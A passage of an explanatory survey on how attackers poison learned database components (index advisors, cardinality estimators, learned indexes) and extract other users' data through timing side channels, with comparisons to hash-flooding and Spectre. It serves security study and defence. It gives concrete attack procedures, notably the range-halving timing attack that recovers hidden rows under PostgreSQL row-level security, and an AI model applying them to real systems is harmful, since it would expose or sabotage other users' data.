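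The researchers tested four learned advisors, some in two versions, on two benchmarks. PIPA caused damage on average in every case. In the main tests, the attacker supplied half of the retraining queries, which is a large share, but the attack also worked against every advisor with one poison query for every 100 normal ones, and the damage to one version of DQN was 0.32. Three of the attack methods made the most vulnerable advisor, DRLindex, lose 96 percent of its benefit in one test.

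In PIPA, as in PACE, the attacker can observe the model, here through the indexes that the advisor recommends. An ordinary shop might notice only that some of its queries had become faster. Zheng and colleagues also tried a version that needs no access to the recommendations, because it skips the probing and writes queries for randomly chosen columns. It was unreliable and usually did less damage than PIPA. Against an advisor called SWIRL, its queries sometimes improved performance by up to 40 percent, though random variations of the normal queries also helped in that test. On the benchmark with more columns, however, it sometimes did as much damage as PIPA.

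The attacker therefore gained a clear advantage from seeing the recommendations, but little more from seeing the model's internals. A version of PIPA that read the advisors' parameters did about as well as the version that probed the advisors, but worse against DQN. DQN gave weight to only four columns, so its parameters didn't reveal how the others ranked. Probing also took few rounds on the smaller benchmark, where four were enough for the best result against DQN and two worked well against SWIRL.

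As with PACE, ordinary data undid much of the damage. Retraining the poisoned SWIRL on the normal workload brought its reward back up to 17.6, compared with 20.5 before the attack.

A conventional advisor scores zero on this measure by definition, because it keeps no memory of past workloads. But a shop that sends many queries could still affect its recommendations while those queries are part of the current workload. *TRAP*, by Zhou, Lin and colleagues, searches for slight alterations to queries that make an advisor recommend poor indexes. For example, a query for one type of film might ask for another type instead. *TRAP* tested ten advisors, some conventional and some learned, and found weaknesses in them. None of them retrained on the altered queries, so these were adversarial inputs, not poisoning. Conventional advisors can therefore give unstable recommendations too, but only an advisor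 that learns can carry the damage over to later workloads.

### Rewards that the attacker cannot set

Learning from rewards can help an attacker in a way that learning row counts does not, because the database can measure the running time only of the plan it chose. It can count the rows a finished query matched whichever plan it used.

Researchers call a model that learns from such partial feedback a bandit, after the slot machine. A gambler sees what the chosen machine pays but not what the others would have paid. A contextual bandit also receives a description of the situation, called the context, before it chooses. In a query optimizer such as Bao, the context is the query, the choices are plans, and a faster query earns a higher reward.

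*Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (2020) proves that an attacker can steer LinUCB, a standard contextual bandit algorithm, without controlling the rewards. By changing only the contexts, the attacker can make LinUCB almost always pick from a set of choices the attacker prefers. The average change per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. In *Learning to Attack* (2026), the attacker sees each true context and the resulting choice, but not the rewards or the bandit's parameters, and alters the contexts within a fixed budget.

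These results do not carry over directly to a database user. *Efficient Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (2021) explains that context poisoning changes the context the bandit observes but not the reward. The bandit then learns from the description of one situation paired with the reward from another. A shop cannot do this to the victim's queries. It can only add its own queries, each paired with its own running time. It can distort the rewards themselves only by keeping the machine busy while other queries run.

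Genuine queries could still do lasting damage because the optimizer measures only the plan it runs. Suppose one of the victim's queries takes 12 milliseconds with an index and 400 with a full table scan. The attacker runs similar-looking queries that really are slow with the index, until the optimizer predicts that the victim's query will take 600 milliseconds with the index. The optimizer then chooses the scan, measures the 400 milliseconds it expected, and gets no sign of an error. If the attacker had made a slow plan look fast instead, the victim's next query would have revealed the mistake. How long the damage lasts depends on how often the optimizer tries plans that it expects to be worse.

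Zheng and colleagues observed something similar in DBAbandit, an index advisor that uses a bandit algorithm. After PIPA's attack with mid-ranked columns, the advisor's choices earned a reward of about 9, high enough that it did not look for new candidates. An attack with low-ranked columns left it with rewards of zero, so it searched for new candidates and found the best index.

*Learned Systems Security* calls for more research on poisoning by attackers who have limited control over a model's inputs, and especially over the signal it learns from. PACE and PIPA partly address this, since the system produces the labels or rewards in both, but they also let the attacker see what the model recommends or predicts. PIPA's version without probing comes closest to testing an attacker who can neither set the rewards nor see the model's output, and it sometimes improved the victim's performance.

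## Attacking a model that cannot be inspected

An attacker can lack knowledge of the model (its type, settings and parameters), of the stored data, or of how their own actions affect the system. The attacker in the shop database may have learned from the product's documentation which type of estimator it uses. They know their own orders but not the victim's, and they can time their own queries but cannot see a forecast.

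The label "black-box" usually refers only to the model. PACE's attacker started with no knowledge of the model, but saw its estimates and trained a surrogate to match them. An attacker who knows the data may not need to see any estimates.

### The data as a surrogate

In *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on All Learned Cardinality Estimators*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked six estimators without using any information about them. They reasoned that every good estimator's forecasts are close to the true row counts in its training data. The attacker can therefore plan with the true counts, as if the database used a perfect estimator, which they call an oracle.

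Even an oracle is right only about the data it learned from. Let D be the data in the table when a query runs, and D′ the data at the time of training. If query q matches C(q) rows in D and C′(q) rows in D′, the oracle forecasts C′(q), and its error is

Q-error = max((C′(q) + 1) / (C(q) + 1), (C(q) + 1) / (C′(q) + 1))

The added ones prevent division by zero. D and D′ may differ by at most K rows of one table, and within that limit the attacker tries to maximize the total Q-error over a set of target queries.

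Some rows matter much more than others, because queries often join tables. If a customer has 4,000 orders, that customer's single row contributes 4,000 rows to a query that lists customers with their orders. Li and colleagues call this number the row's joint weight, w. The two counts are related by

C′(qⱼ) = C(qⱼ) + Σ βᵢwᵢⱼ

where βᵢ is −1 if the training data lacks row i, 0 if it contains the row as usual, and k if it contains k extra copies.

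Missing rows do far more damage than extra ones. Suppose a query matches 999 rows. If the training data lacks all of them, the Q-error is 1,000. To cause the same error with extra rows, the attacker would have to add 999,000 matching copies.

### One inserted row and a slow join

In the researchers' example, someone inserts a single row with the ID 2 after the database has trained its estimator. One row is too small a change to trigger retraining, so the estimator still predicts that queries about ID 2 will return no rows. The optimizer then chooses a slow way to join the tables.

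The shop database can supply some numbers. Suppose 100,000 orders carry the campaign number 2, but the table of campaigns has no row for it yet. A query that looks up campaign 2, finds its orders and matches them with a million delivery records returns nothing, and the estimator learns this. Then somebody adds the missing campaign, and all 100,000 orders match. The optimizer can match them with the delivery records in two ways:

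- **Hash join.** The database builds a lookup table from the orders and reads the delivery records once. This takes about 100,000 + 1,000,000 = 1.1 million steps.
- **Nested loop.** For each order, the database goes through all the delivery records. This takes 100,000 × 1,000,000 = 100 billion steps.

If the optimizer's estimate is at most one order, the nested loop appears to need only a million steps and no lookup table, so it looks like the better choice.

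In the film benchmark, the attack changed the plan for one query in a similar way and added about 92,000 seconds (more than 25 hours) to the query's running time.

The example depends on orders that refer to a nonexistent campaign. Many databases can enforce a foreign key, a rule that forbids such references. The 100,000 orders could not then have existed before the campaign, and the attacker would have to insert them as well.

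### Why the best attack is hard to find

The effect of leaving out one row often depends on which others are missing. Suppose a query returns 1,000 rows, 500 from each of two customers. The Q-error is 1,001/501, or about 2, if the training data lacks one customer, and 1,001 if it lacks both. An attacker with many target queries therefore wants to leave out as many complete pairs as possible.

Li and colleagues use this to prove that finding the best attack is NP-hard. They draw a dot for each row and a line between two dots for each query that depends on those two rows. The attacker has to pick K dots with as many lines between them as possible, which is the NP-hard densest-K-subgraph problem. In their example, with seven rows and nine queries, the best four-row attack deletes rows that are all linked to one another, which empties six queries.

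No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, which Li and colleagues find somewhat reassuring for database administrators. But an attacker only needs a set of rows that does harm, even if another set would do more.

Their algorithm simply takes the best next step. It tries deleting and duplicating each row, keeps the change that raises the total Q-error most, and repeats this K times. If the attacker can only add copies, the result is optimal, because each copy adds a fixed amount to the total. If the attacker can only delete, the result is at least (1 − κ) times the optimum, where

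1 − κ = the smallest possible ratio between two gains from deleting the same row, after different earlier deletions

This guarantee can be trivial. In the example with two customers, deleting one gains about 1 if the other is still there and about 999 if not, and the exact ratio of these gains is 1/1,001. The optimum is 1,001, so the attack is guaranteed only a Q-error of at least 1, which even a perfect forecast has. For attacks that mix deletions and copies, the guarantee covers only two special cases. In the first, the attacker knows in advance whether each query's count will go up or down. In the second, there are more queries than permitted changes, and each query depends on at most two rows of the attacked table and returns a very large result.

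The case for the algorithm therefore rests mainly on experiments.

### How six estimators fared

Li and colleagues tested two query-driven estimators, two data-driven ones and two hybrids, which combine a query with statistics about the data. They passed the forecasts to PostgreSQL and measured how long the queries took. They used the film database, with 62 million rows, and STATS, with about a million rows from Stack Exchange.

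Changing 0.8 percent of the rows in the whole film database raised the 90th-percentile Q-error a thousandfold and made processing up to 20 times slower. All the changes were in the table of film titles, where the attacker could alter 20 percent of the rows, or about 500,000. On STATS, the attacker could alter 20 percent of the posts, or about 18,000 rows.

The thousandfold increase is a rough summary of very different results:

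| Estimator | Type | 90th-percentile Q-error, films | 90th-percentile Q-error, STATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LWNN | Query-driven | 65 → 32,900 | 26 → 24,300 |
| MSCN | Query-driven | 14 → 6,200 | 99 → 4,630,000 |
| NeuroCard | Data-driven | 3.3 → 2,970 | 1,090 → 180,000 |
| FactorJoin | Data-driven | 6.8 → 156,000 | 41 → 2,100 |
| ALECE | Hybrid | 2.6 → 9,320 | 3.0 → 32,300 |
| RobustMSCN | Hybrid | 4.4 → 815 | 5.2 → 2,390 |
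| Oracle | Perfect on its training data | 1 → 123,000,000 | 1 → 102,000,000 |

The attack increased the oracle's error far more than any real estimator's. The oracle's median Q-error on STATS rose to 16,600, while the medians of the two data-driven estimators and the two hybrids stayed between 5 and 16. Real estimators evidently do not follow the true counts as closely as the argument assumes. The attack still worked on all six, so the surrogate did not need to be exact.

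PACE had no effect on the two data-driven estimators, NeuroCard and FactorJoin, so an attacker who can only run queries may be unable to harm an estimator that an attacker with write access can harm badly.

Slowdowns again varied less than errors. RobustMSCN became only 1.58 times slower, probably in part because it received up-to-date information with each query, including PostgreSQL's own estimates and samples of the current data. With LWNN, which slowed down most, the optimizer used 128 percent more nested loops and 27 percent fewer hash joins on the film database.

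All six estimators were learned. A conventional estimator's statistics also go out of date, so these results don't show that switching to a learned estimator made the database more vulnerable to this attack.

### A black box with open data

Li and colleagues accurately call their attack black-box with respect to the model, but the attacker knows everything relevant about the data. The attacker has the target queries and every row of their results, and can group those results by the attacked table's key to calculate how much each row contributes to each query. The attacker knows nothing else about the data, but rows that contribute to none of the target queries are irrelevant to the plan.

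The shop attacker has much less knowledge and control because of the access rule. They can delete or duplicate only their own rows, and would have to guess which queries the victim runs and which rows those queries depend on. An employee with broad read and write permission but no access to the optimizer would fit the assumptions better.

Timing matters too. In every experiment, the estimator trained on the altered data and then forecast row counts for the unaltered data. An attacker could bring this about in two ways:

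- **After training.** The attacker waits until the database has trained its estimator, then changes the table. Rows inserted at this point are the missing rows that do the most damage.
- **Around training.** The attacker changes the table shortly before the database retrains, and reverses the changes afterwards. The model is then new but already wrong.

Frequent retraining limits the first method, but it helps the attacker with the second if the attacker can predict the schedule. None of the experiments tested an estimator that trained on the altered data and then served the same data. An oracle would make no errors in that case, because D and D′ would be identical.

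Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which outdated estimators still performed well after more than 30 percent of the data had changed. In their own experiments, changing random rows increased the 90th-percentile Q-error by a factor of at most 1.6, while changing deliberately selected rows increased it by a factor of at least 50. Both attacks had the same budget for changing the table, so the difference came from knowing which rows mattered.

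### Poison keys for an index with unknown settings

Learned indexes allow a similar test, because an attacker can know all the keys but not the index's settings. Sato and colleagues chose poison keys for a PGM-index with one error limit ε, then inserted them into the data for an index with a different limit. The attack worked best when the two limits matched, but was still substantially effective when they did not.

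The length of the runs of poison keys helps explain the loss. The attack uses runs of up to 2ε + 1 keys, which is 129 for ε = 64 and 257 for ε = 128. If the attacker plans for 64 and the index uses 128, a flat line can cover even the longest run with a maximum error of 64, which leaves half the permitted error for the keys that follow. If the attacker plans for 128 and the index uses 64, the longest runs are about twice as long as necessary, so the budget covers fewer segments.

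In both cases, the runs still create sharp bends in the CDF, which straight lines fit poorly whatever the limit. Sato and colleagues suggest this may be why the attack still works despite the mismatch. It also fits their finding that the same keys harm other learned indexes. They describe the attacker as grey-box and suggest that an attacker with less knowledge could first estimate the key distribution, or ε itself, from limited observations.

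The attacker in this test still knows every key. Without that knowledge, attacks on a running ALEX that used a surrogate built from artificial keys did much less damage when those keys matched the real ones poorly.

### Learning from the system's answers

An attacker who sees the effect of each action can start with much less information. Research on cardinality sketches shows how much this feedback can reveal. A cardinality sketch is a small summary used to estimate the number of distinct items in a set, such as visitors to a website. Each sketch, though not learned, depends on a hidden random choice that an attacker can try to discover.

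HyperLogLog, the most widely used sketch, uses a hash function to assign every item a fixed, random-looking number. It sorts the items into k groups and stores the smallest number in each group, rounded. A larger set tends to have smaller minimums, so HyperLogLog can estimate the set's size from them. With k = 104, the typical error is about 10 percent.

Ahmadian and Cohen (2024), in *Unmasking Vulnerabilities*, attacked HyperLogLog without knowing its hash function:

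1. The attacker picks a fixed pool of items, such as 5,000 random strings.
2. For each query, they put a random half of the pool into a set and ask for its estimated size.
3. For each item, they average the inverse of the estimates over all the queries that included it.
4. They sort the items by this average.

An item with an unusually small number raises the estimate whenever it is present, so its average is low. The effect on any one answer is small, but it becomes visible over many queries. A set built from the items with the lowest averages looks much larger than it is, and one built from the items with the highest averages looks much smaller.

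The number of queries an attacker needs grows with the sketch size, k. In tests with k between 64 and 2,048, 4k queries (256 to 8,192) were enough to produce sets whose size the estimator misjudged by 40 percent. In a separate test with k = 104, the attack worked well with 4,096 queries, and more queries added little.

The attacker can choose all these queries in advance. The answers may all be accurate, and only the set that the attacker later assembles from them is harmful. Ahmadian and Cohen point out that someone might therefore be able to build such a set just by observing a system's normal workload.

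Some estimators can resist this simple attack, for instance by using only part of the sketch for each answer. The researchers therefore designed a second attack that adapts its queries to earlier answers and needs roughly k² queries to defeat any estimator for these sketches. *One Attack to Rule Them All* (Cohen, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) extended the k² result to broad classes of sketches.

In this attack, each answer can be a single bit indicating whether the set is small or large. The attacker raises an item's score when the item appears in a set that the system classifies as large. The attacker adds high-scoring items to a growing group and includes that group in every later query. Eventually this group determines almost the whole sketch, so the estimator can no longer estimate how many other items are present.

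This limit is tight up to logarithmic factors. A system that keeps k independent sketches and answers each query from a randomly chosen one can withstand roughly k² adaptive queries.

The single-bit result is relevant to the shop attacker because a noticeable change of plan is also a one-bit answer. But the theorems don't cover learned estimators, and they assume the hidden part stays fixed, while the shop's estimator changes whenever the database retrains it. Response times are also noisy. The results suggest that one bit per query could be enough, but they don't show how many queries an attacker would need.

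### Which missing knowledge protected the system

| Attack | Model | Stored data | Effects of own actions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, chosen rows | Unknown | Known where it matters | Not used | 90th-percentile Q-error at least 50 times higher |
| Li and colleagues, random rows | Unknown | Not used | Not used | At most 1.6 times higher |
| Sato and colleagues, wrong ε | Partly known | Known | Not used | Weaker, but still effective |
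| PACE | Unknown | Row counts only | Sees estimates | Average Q-error 26 to 370 times higher |
| Ahmadian and Cohen | Hash function unknown | Chosen by the attacker | Sees estimates | Set sizes wrong by 40 percent |
| Random keys inserted into a running ALEX | Not used | Only the key range | Not used | Often as harmful as planned keys |

Hiding the model did little to protect the system in these studies. Attackers who knew the data could calculate roughly what any accurate model would learn from it, and attackers who saw the model's estimates could work out enough about it to make those estimates wrong.

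Hiding the data hindered attackers more than hiding the model did. Random changes barely affected the estimators, and random keys inserted before construction barely enlarged most PGM-indexes. ALEX is the main exception, because an attacker can slow it down or crash it without knowing which keys it contains.

The value of feedback depended on what else the attacker knew. Li et al. and Sato et al. had the data, so they planned their attacks without feedback. The attack on HyperLogLog relied entirely on feedback, and poisoning an index advisor became unreliable without it.

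This makes the shop database's ordinary access rule a more important protection than secrecy about the estimator. But the rule protects less when the data is easy to guess. If the victim numbers its orders consecutively, an attacker can place one order on its website and learn from the number on the receipt roughly where the other keys are.

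## Learning about other users from response times

The access rule in the shop database stops the attacker from reading the victim's rows, but the attacker can still time their own queries. Each response time depends partly on a prediction by a model trained on everyone's data. The attacks described so far used this shared model to harm the victim, but it can also leak information about the victim to the attacker.

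A response time can show what the system did with a prediction, such as which plan it ran or how long it searched, though not the prediction itself. Schuster and colleagues built one attack that revealed queries previously sent to the optimizer Bao and another that revealed the distribution of other users' keys in a PGM-index.

### How Bao chooses a plan

*Bao* (Marcus, Negi and colleagues, 2020) describes an optimizer that keeps the conventional one in place and steers it with hints, which are on-off settings such as "do not use loop joins". Switching loop joins off made one benchmark query three times faster and another almost 50 times slower, so the best setting depends on the query.

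Bao's standard configuration has 48 sets of hints, or options. Each one allows some of three methods for joining tables and some of three methods for reading them. When a query arrives, Bao goes through four steps:

1. The conventional optimizer produces a plan under each option.
2. Bao converts each plan into a tree of numbers, which records the type of each operation and its estimated row count and cost.
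3. A neural network predicts how long each plan would take.
4. The database runs the plan with the best prediction, and Bao stores that plan with its measured time.

After every 100 queries, Bao retrains the network on a random sample of the most recent 2,000. It samples with replacement, so some queries appear several times and others not at all. This randomness makes Bao try plans that it might otherwise never test.

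The trees contain no table or column names, so Bao can keep working when the database's structure changes. Leaving out the names also makes different users' queries more alike as inputs to Bao. The shop's cardinality estimator used the account as a feature, so the attacker's queries always differed somewhat from the victim's. In Bao, the account matters only if it changes the plan or its estimates. If two shops' queries lead to similar plans, what Bao learns from one shop's queries affects how it handles the other's.

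### From a response time to a past query

A timing attack on Bao can have two stages. In the first, the attacker works out which option Bao chose. Suppose a query takes 40 milliseconds under option A, 120 under option B and 900 under option C. If the attacker submits the query and gets the answer after 125 milliseconds, Bao almost certainly chose B.

The attacker now has a hard label, which is the model's decision without any of the 48 predictions behind it. The network does not change until it is retrained, so the attacker can repeat a noisy measurement several times.

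In the second stage, the attacker uses the option to infer whether the query was in the last training batch. This works if Bao tends to choose differently after training on the query. For example, suppose someone trains 50 copies of Bao on batches that contain the query and 50 on batches that do not:

| Option chosen | Query in the batch | Query not in the batch |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 49 |
| B | 10 | 1 |

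If the attacker sees option B and concludes that somebody ran the query recently, they are right in 10 cases out of 11, a precision of about 0.91. But option B appears in only 10 of the 50 cases in which somebody did run the query, so the recall is 0.2. The attacker learns very little from option A about whether somebody ran the query.

The attacker may also be able to conclude that nobody ran the query recently. If Bao picks an obviously slow plan for it, the recent training data probably does not include a slow run of that plan, which suggests that the query was not in the batch. A good plan is weaker evidence that somebody did run the query, because Bao could have learned to pick it from similar queries.

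Learning that the victim has not run a query recently is usually less valuable than learning that they have. If the victim runs the query in one batch out of 20, someone who always guesses that it was absent is right 95 percent of the time without timing anything. It is also harder to conclude correctly that a rare query was run. Suppose Bao chooses option B 20 percent of the time after training on the query and 2 percent of the time otherwise. If the query is in half of all batches, option B indicates its presence with a precision of 0.91. If it is in one batch out of 20, the precision falls to about 0.34, because most appearances of option B are false alarms.

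### What the Bao attack assumes

To identify an option from the target query's speed, the attacker has to know how long that query takes under each option. Someone with a copy of the data and a list of Bao's options could measure this in advance. The shop attacker does not have the victim's rows, and their own version of the victim's query runs on different data. They could still time their own version under each option if the database lets ordinary users set the same hints. Those timings would tell them which option Bao chose for their query, but they would also have to know how the victim's query affects that choice.

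Bao's standard configuration also makes a single query hard to detect, because the query is only one of 2,000 examples. Random sampling leaves out any given example about 37 percent of the time, so the current network may not have trained on a query that the victim ran. Each query stays in the store for about 20 retrainings, which makes it hard to tell when someone ran it.

The attacker's own test query also goes into the store. Bao may then train on it, so a second test could detect only the attacker's first test. With the standard settings, the attacker has to wait until 2,000 newer queries have pushed the test query out of the store before testing again.

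Later optimizers of this type choose more cautiously. *HERO* (2024) reports that Microsoft's QO-Advisor, a production system that builds on Bao, changes only one hint at a time and checks the changes with A/B tests. *Low Rank Learning for Offline Query Optimization* (2025) describes a design that tests alternative plans offline and stores one only if it is faster than the default. The database then uses the stored plan when an eligible query arrives.

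This removes the leak through frequent retraining but could open another. If an attacker submits a query for the first time and it runs much faster than it would under the default plan, the database must already have had a better plan for it, perhaps because another user runs that query regularly. The attacker would then learn about another user's long-standing habit rather than about the last batch.

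### Timing lookups of one's own keys

The six orders used earlier show how a learned index can leak. When the victim's orders are 3, 5, 6 and 7, the fitted line sends a lookup for the attacker's order 25 straight to the correct slot, slot 5. If the victim's orders are 21, 22, 23 and 24 instead, order 25 is still in slot 5, but the new line predicts 3.25, so the search starts at slot 3 and takes two extra steps.

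In both cases, the attacker looks up only their own order and gets the same row, but the delay differs. From this difference, they can tell that the victim's keys are probably bunched near 25. They cannot tell what the keys are, because orders 20, 21, 22 and 23 would cause the same two-step error.

Schuster and colleagues also attacked the PGM-index, which fits many line segments to the keys within a fixed error limit, ε. The attacker likewise timed only lookups of their own keys. The leak probably arises because keys that straight lines fit badly need more segments, which slows lookups.

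An attacker has to allow for other explanations of a change in response time. Lookups may slow down because the victim has added more keys of the same kind, or speed up because an earlier lookup left useful data in the processor's cache.

The attacker learns about the distribution of the other keys, not the keys themselves. The distribution can still matter if it reveals something about the victim. For instance, a shop that numbers its orders consecutively produces different keys from one that issues random numbers, and the attacker could use that knowledge to plan a poisoning attack. But an attacker with no candidate distributions in mind would find it hard to interpret a response time.

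Small differences in lookup time are also hard to detect from outside the database. Suppose two distributions lead to lookup times 50 nanoseconds apart. If single measurements on the same machine have a standard deviation of one microsecond, it takes 6,400 lookups to reduce the standard error to a quarter of the gap. Over a network with a standard deviation of 0.1 milliseconds, it takes 64 million. The attacker could do better with one query that makes the database perform many lookups. Over 100,000 lookups, the gap would add up to 5 milliseconds.

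### Why a worst-case guarantee does not stop the leak

The PGM-index guarantees a limit on the work a lookup takes, which helps against attackers who want to slow it down. The timing attack can still work within that limit because it depends on whether two lookups take different amounts of time. Sato and colleagues cite it as evidence that such indexes are vulnerable.

Suppose a database limited every lookup to at most 400 nanoseconds. If lookups took 300 nanoseconds with one distribution of the victim's keys and 350 with another, both times would be within the limit, but the attacker could still tell the two distributions apart. To stop the leak, lookup time would have to be the same regardless of what the other users had stored.

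A smaller ε does not achieve this, because the number of segments still depends on the data. A learned index saves work by adapting to easy data, so it must save less on harder data. A B-tree avoids this difference because it does not use regularity in the keys to save work.

A slowdown too small to matter for performance can still leak information. No shop would notice if its lookups took 50 nanoseconds longer, so the delay is useless for sabotage. An attacker can still use it as a signal if it is large enough to detect after averaging out the noise.

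### Learned Bloom filters

Researchers have also found a timing leak in learned Bloom filters. A Bloom filter is a compact structure that checks whether an item might be in a set. It can wrongly report that an absent item is present, but it never misses one that is there. A database can use it to skip slow searches for absent items.

In the usual learned Bloom filter, a model first predicts whether an item is a member. If the prediction is negative, a small conventional filter checks the item again to catch any member the model missed. This second check takes time, so the response time can reveal the model's prediction. An attacker can observe the prediction more directly here than in a learned index because there are only two possible predictions.

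*Exploiting Time Channel Vulnerability of Learned Bloom Filters* (Farwah, Singh and Tan) reports an attack that efficiently recovers the owner's data from such timing. If this is right, the attack obtains more than the PGM attack, which revealed the distribution of the keys. *A Privacy Model for Classical & Learned Bloom Filters* (Tirmazi, 2025) presents the first analysis of what learned Bloom filters reveal under a rigorous definition of privacy, along with versions that satisfy differential privacy.

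### Ordinary indexes can reveal exact keys

Lookup times in a B-tree reveal little about the pattern of the keys, but other operations can reveal more. In *The ND2DB attack*, Futoransky, Saura and Waissbein (2007) recovered another user's exact key by timing insertions.

Inserting a key into a full leaf, one of the bottom nodes of a B-tree, splits the leaf in two, which takes extra time. In MySQL, insertions that caused a split took 73 milliseconds on average, and others took 32. Suppose an attacker inserts consecutive numbers into a leaf with room for 500 keys. The leaf splits after a predictable number of insertions if it contains no hidden keys, and sooner if hidden keys already occupy part of it.

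The attacker uses this to narrow down the position of the next hidden key above a chosen starting point. They divide a range into equal parts, for example ten, test each until they find the one that contains the key, and then divide that part again. Once the remaining range is smaller than a leaf, they try every number in it. The number that the database rejects as a duplicate is the victim's key.

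The timings of single insertions were too noisy to classify reliably, so Futoransky and colleagues looked for slow insertions spaced exactly one leaf apart. Nine of their eleven runs found a 64-bit key, each using about 12,600 to 15,700 insertions and taking 8.5 to just over 11 minutes. Both failures occurred with the largest table, which had only 1,001 keys. The attack depends on exactly how MySQL splits its leaves, so it would have to be redesigned for another database.

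Attackers who can only read may learn much more. PostgreSQL's row-level security is the kind of access rule that separates the shops. To run a query quickly, the database may first use an index to find all matching rows, including hidden ones, and then apply the access rule to each. A query that matches one hidden row returns an empty answer, just like a query that matches nothing, but it takes longer because the database has to check the rule.

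Dar, Hershcovitch and Morrison (2023), in *RLS Side Channels*, used this delay to test whether a particular value exists in hidden rows. Finding a nine-digit number this way, such as a US social security number, could take a billion tests. Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, tested ranges instead. They checked each half of the range from 0 to 999,999,999 for hidden numbers, then kept splitting and checking any half that contained one, reaching an exact value after about 30 halvings.

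The attackers first time two queries whose results they know, one that matches nothing and one that matches a single row. If a new query takes longer than the midpoint of those two times, they conclude that it matched something. Unlike the attacker of Bao, they need no copy of the data and no model of how the optimizer learns.

On a test database with a million patients, this method recovered 99.99 percent of the social security numbers in about two and a half hours, using 40 million queries. Espiritu and Cash then combined conditions to find which numbers, postcodes and ages belonged together. Given the values in each column, they reconstructed all 100,000 hidden rows, with no false ones, in about 1.3 hours.

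Neither distance nor a busy processor prevented the attack. With the attacker about 3,000 kilometres away and no other load on the server, measuring each query once gave the right answer 99.8 percent of the time. On a local connection with the processor 95 percent busy, repeating each measurement four times gave the right answer about 99.9 percent of the time.

The type of access rule mattered more. These results come from a rule that looks up each user's clinic in a second table, which makes every check slow and so easy to notice. With a simpler rule that reads the clinic from a session setting, a single measurement was right only 73 percent of the time on an idle server, and eight repetitions raised this to 96 percent. The data also fitted in memory, so slow disk reads didn't obscure the signal.

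| Attack | What the attacker does | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Bao | Times a target query | Sometimes, whether somebody ran it recently |
| PGM-index | Times lookups of their own keys | Something about the distribution of the other keys |
| B-tree in MySQL | Times about 13,000 insertions | One exact key |
| PostgreSQL with row-level security | Times millions of read-only queries | Whole hidden rows |

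The conventional databases leaked far more in these experiments than Bao or the PGM-index did, partly because the attacker can ask them more precise questions. A range query tests a specific statement about the hidden rows, whereas the shape of a fitted line depends on all of them at once. Researchers have also had longer to refine attacks on B-trees, so the gap may narrow.

The learned components' leaks can still do harm, because a model can reveal things that an ordinary index does not store. Bao's network depends on past queries, whereas a B-tree on order numbers does not record who looked up what. A learned component also adds its leak to those the database already has. An attacker could use row-level timing to recover the victim's order numbers, then use them to plan the poisoning attacks that require knowing the keys.

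A fix for the timing leak in B-trees may not work in learned indexes. Espiritu and Cash put the clinic's number at the front of each index entry and rewrote the access rule so that the optimizer could use it. Each B-tree search then stayed within the attacker's own clinic, and the timing test did no better than guessing. In a learned index over the same entries, a line segment or a higher-level model could still cover several clinics, so the attacker's lookup times might still depend on other clinics' keys.

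## The same position in processors, networks and language-model services

Attackers slowed systems down with ordinary inputs long before learned indexes existed. Their best-documented targets are hash tables, which use no machine learning but put the attacker in a similar position.

### Hash tables

A hash table stores items in numbered buckets. A hash function turns each key into a bucket number, so a lookup usually checks only one or two items. If many keys share a bucket, the program searches them one by one. Inserting n such keys takes time proportional to n², because the program compares each new key with all the earlier ones.

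*Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (Crosby and Wallach, 2003) showed how to produce such keys on purpose. Crosby and Wallach prepared about 90,000 colliding strings for one version of the programming language Perl, and another set for a later version with a different hash function. Each version took almost two hours to insert the strings designed for it and less than two seconds to insert the other set.

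An attacker of a hash table cannot see the buckets, just as an attacker of a learned system cannot see its predictions. The program also processes the input before it reaches the table, which is the counterpart of translated inputs. Measured labels have no counterpart, because a hash function learns nothing from its keys, so a hash table isn't a learned system.

Translation made some of these attacks harder:

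- **BIND**, a program that looks up internet addresses, has about four layers of software between the network and the table. An attacker has to trace the input through all of them, but the source code is public.
- **Squid**, a web cache, added a counter to each key, which made collisions hard to plan. But a single network packet could convince Squid that it belonged to a cluster, and it then left the counter out. Even so, the attack added only about 1.7 milliseconds per request.
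- **Bro**, an intrusion detector, let the attacker vary the sender's address and the destination port, 48 bits in total. Its hash values had 32 bits, so 2¹⁶ (about 65,000) possible packets shared each value.

Those packets cut Bro's processing rate from 1,200 packets per second to 24, and an attacker sending just 16 kilobits per second made it drop up to 71 percent of its traffic.

Yang and colleagues point out that these attackers knew everything about the hash table. A program can take that knowledge away by choosing a random secret at startup and making the hash function depend on it. Secrecy works better here than for learned indexes and cardinality estimators, because an attacker who knows the stored data cannot use that data to reconstruct a randomly chosen hash function.

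Many programming languages did not adopt this fix for years. In December 2011, oCERT (2011), a group that handled security reports for open-source software, listed Java, PHP, Python and Ruby among the languages with a flaw "practically identical" to the one from 2003. Ruby 1.9 was not affected because it already randomized its hash function. Python's fix left randomization off by default. oCERT (2012) then reported similar collisions in another family of hash functions, which Ruby and Java used.

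Microsoft's *More information about the December 2011 ASP.NET vulnerability* (2011) reports that one request of about 100 kilobytes could occupy a processor core for 90 to 110 seconds. Microsoft said in *ASP.NET Security Update Shipping Thursday, Dec 29th* (2011) that it knew of no attacks on its customers using the flaw.

### Caches and branch predictors

*Learned Systems Security* argues that some old processor components are learned systems, because they adapt to past inputs to run faster. One is the cache, which keeps recently used data in fast memory because a program will probably need it again. Another is the branch predictor, which guesses which way an if-statement will go so that the processor can start executing that path before the condition is evaluated. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the work and takes the other path.

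All three parts of indirection hold for a branch predictor. A program cannot read the prediction. An attacker can influence the predictor only by running code with branches of its own, and the processor records which way each branch went, so the attacker cannot enter a false outcome. But they can run a branch that goes the same way thousands of times. If the predictor uses the same entry for one of the victim's branches, it will predict that the victim's branch goes that way too. Attackers of query-driven estimators similarly submit true but misleading examples.

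Spectre, a family of attacks, exploits this. The mistrained predictor makes the processor briefly run instructions in the victim's program that it should have skipped. These instructions read a secret and load data into the cache from a location that depends on the secret. The processor then discards the results but leaves the data in the cache, and the attacker identifies the location by timing memory accesses.

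Wrong predictions in learned systems could do far more harm than a slowdown, even though they leave the answer correct. Spectre doesn't change the victim's results either, yet it lets the attacker read the victim's memory.

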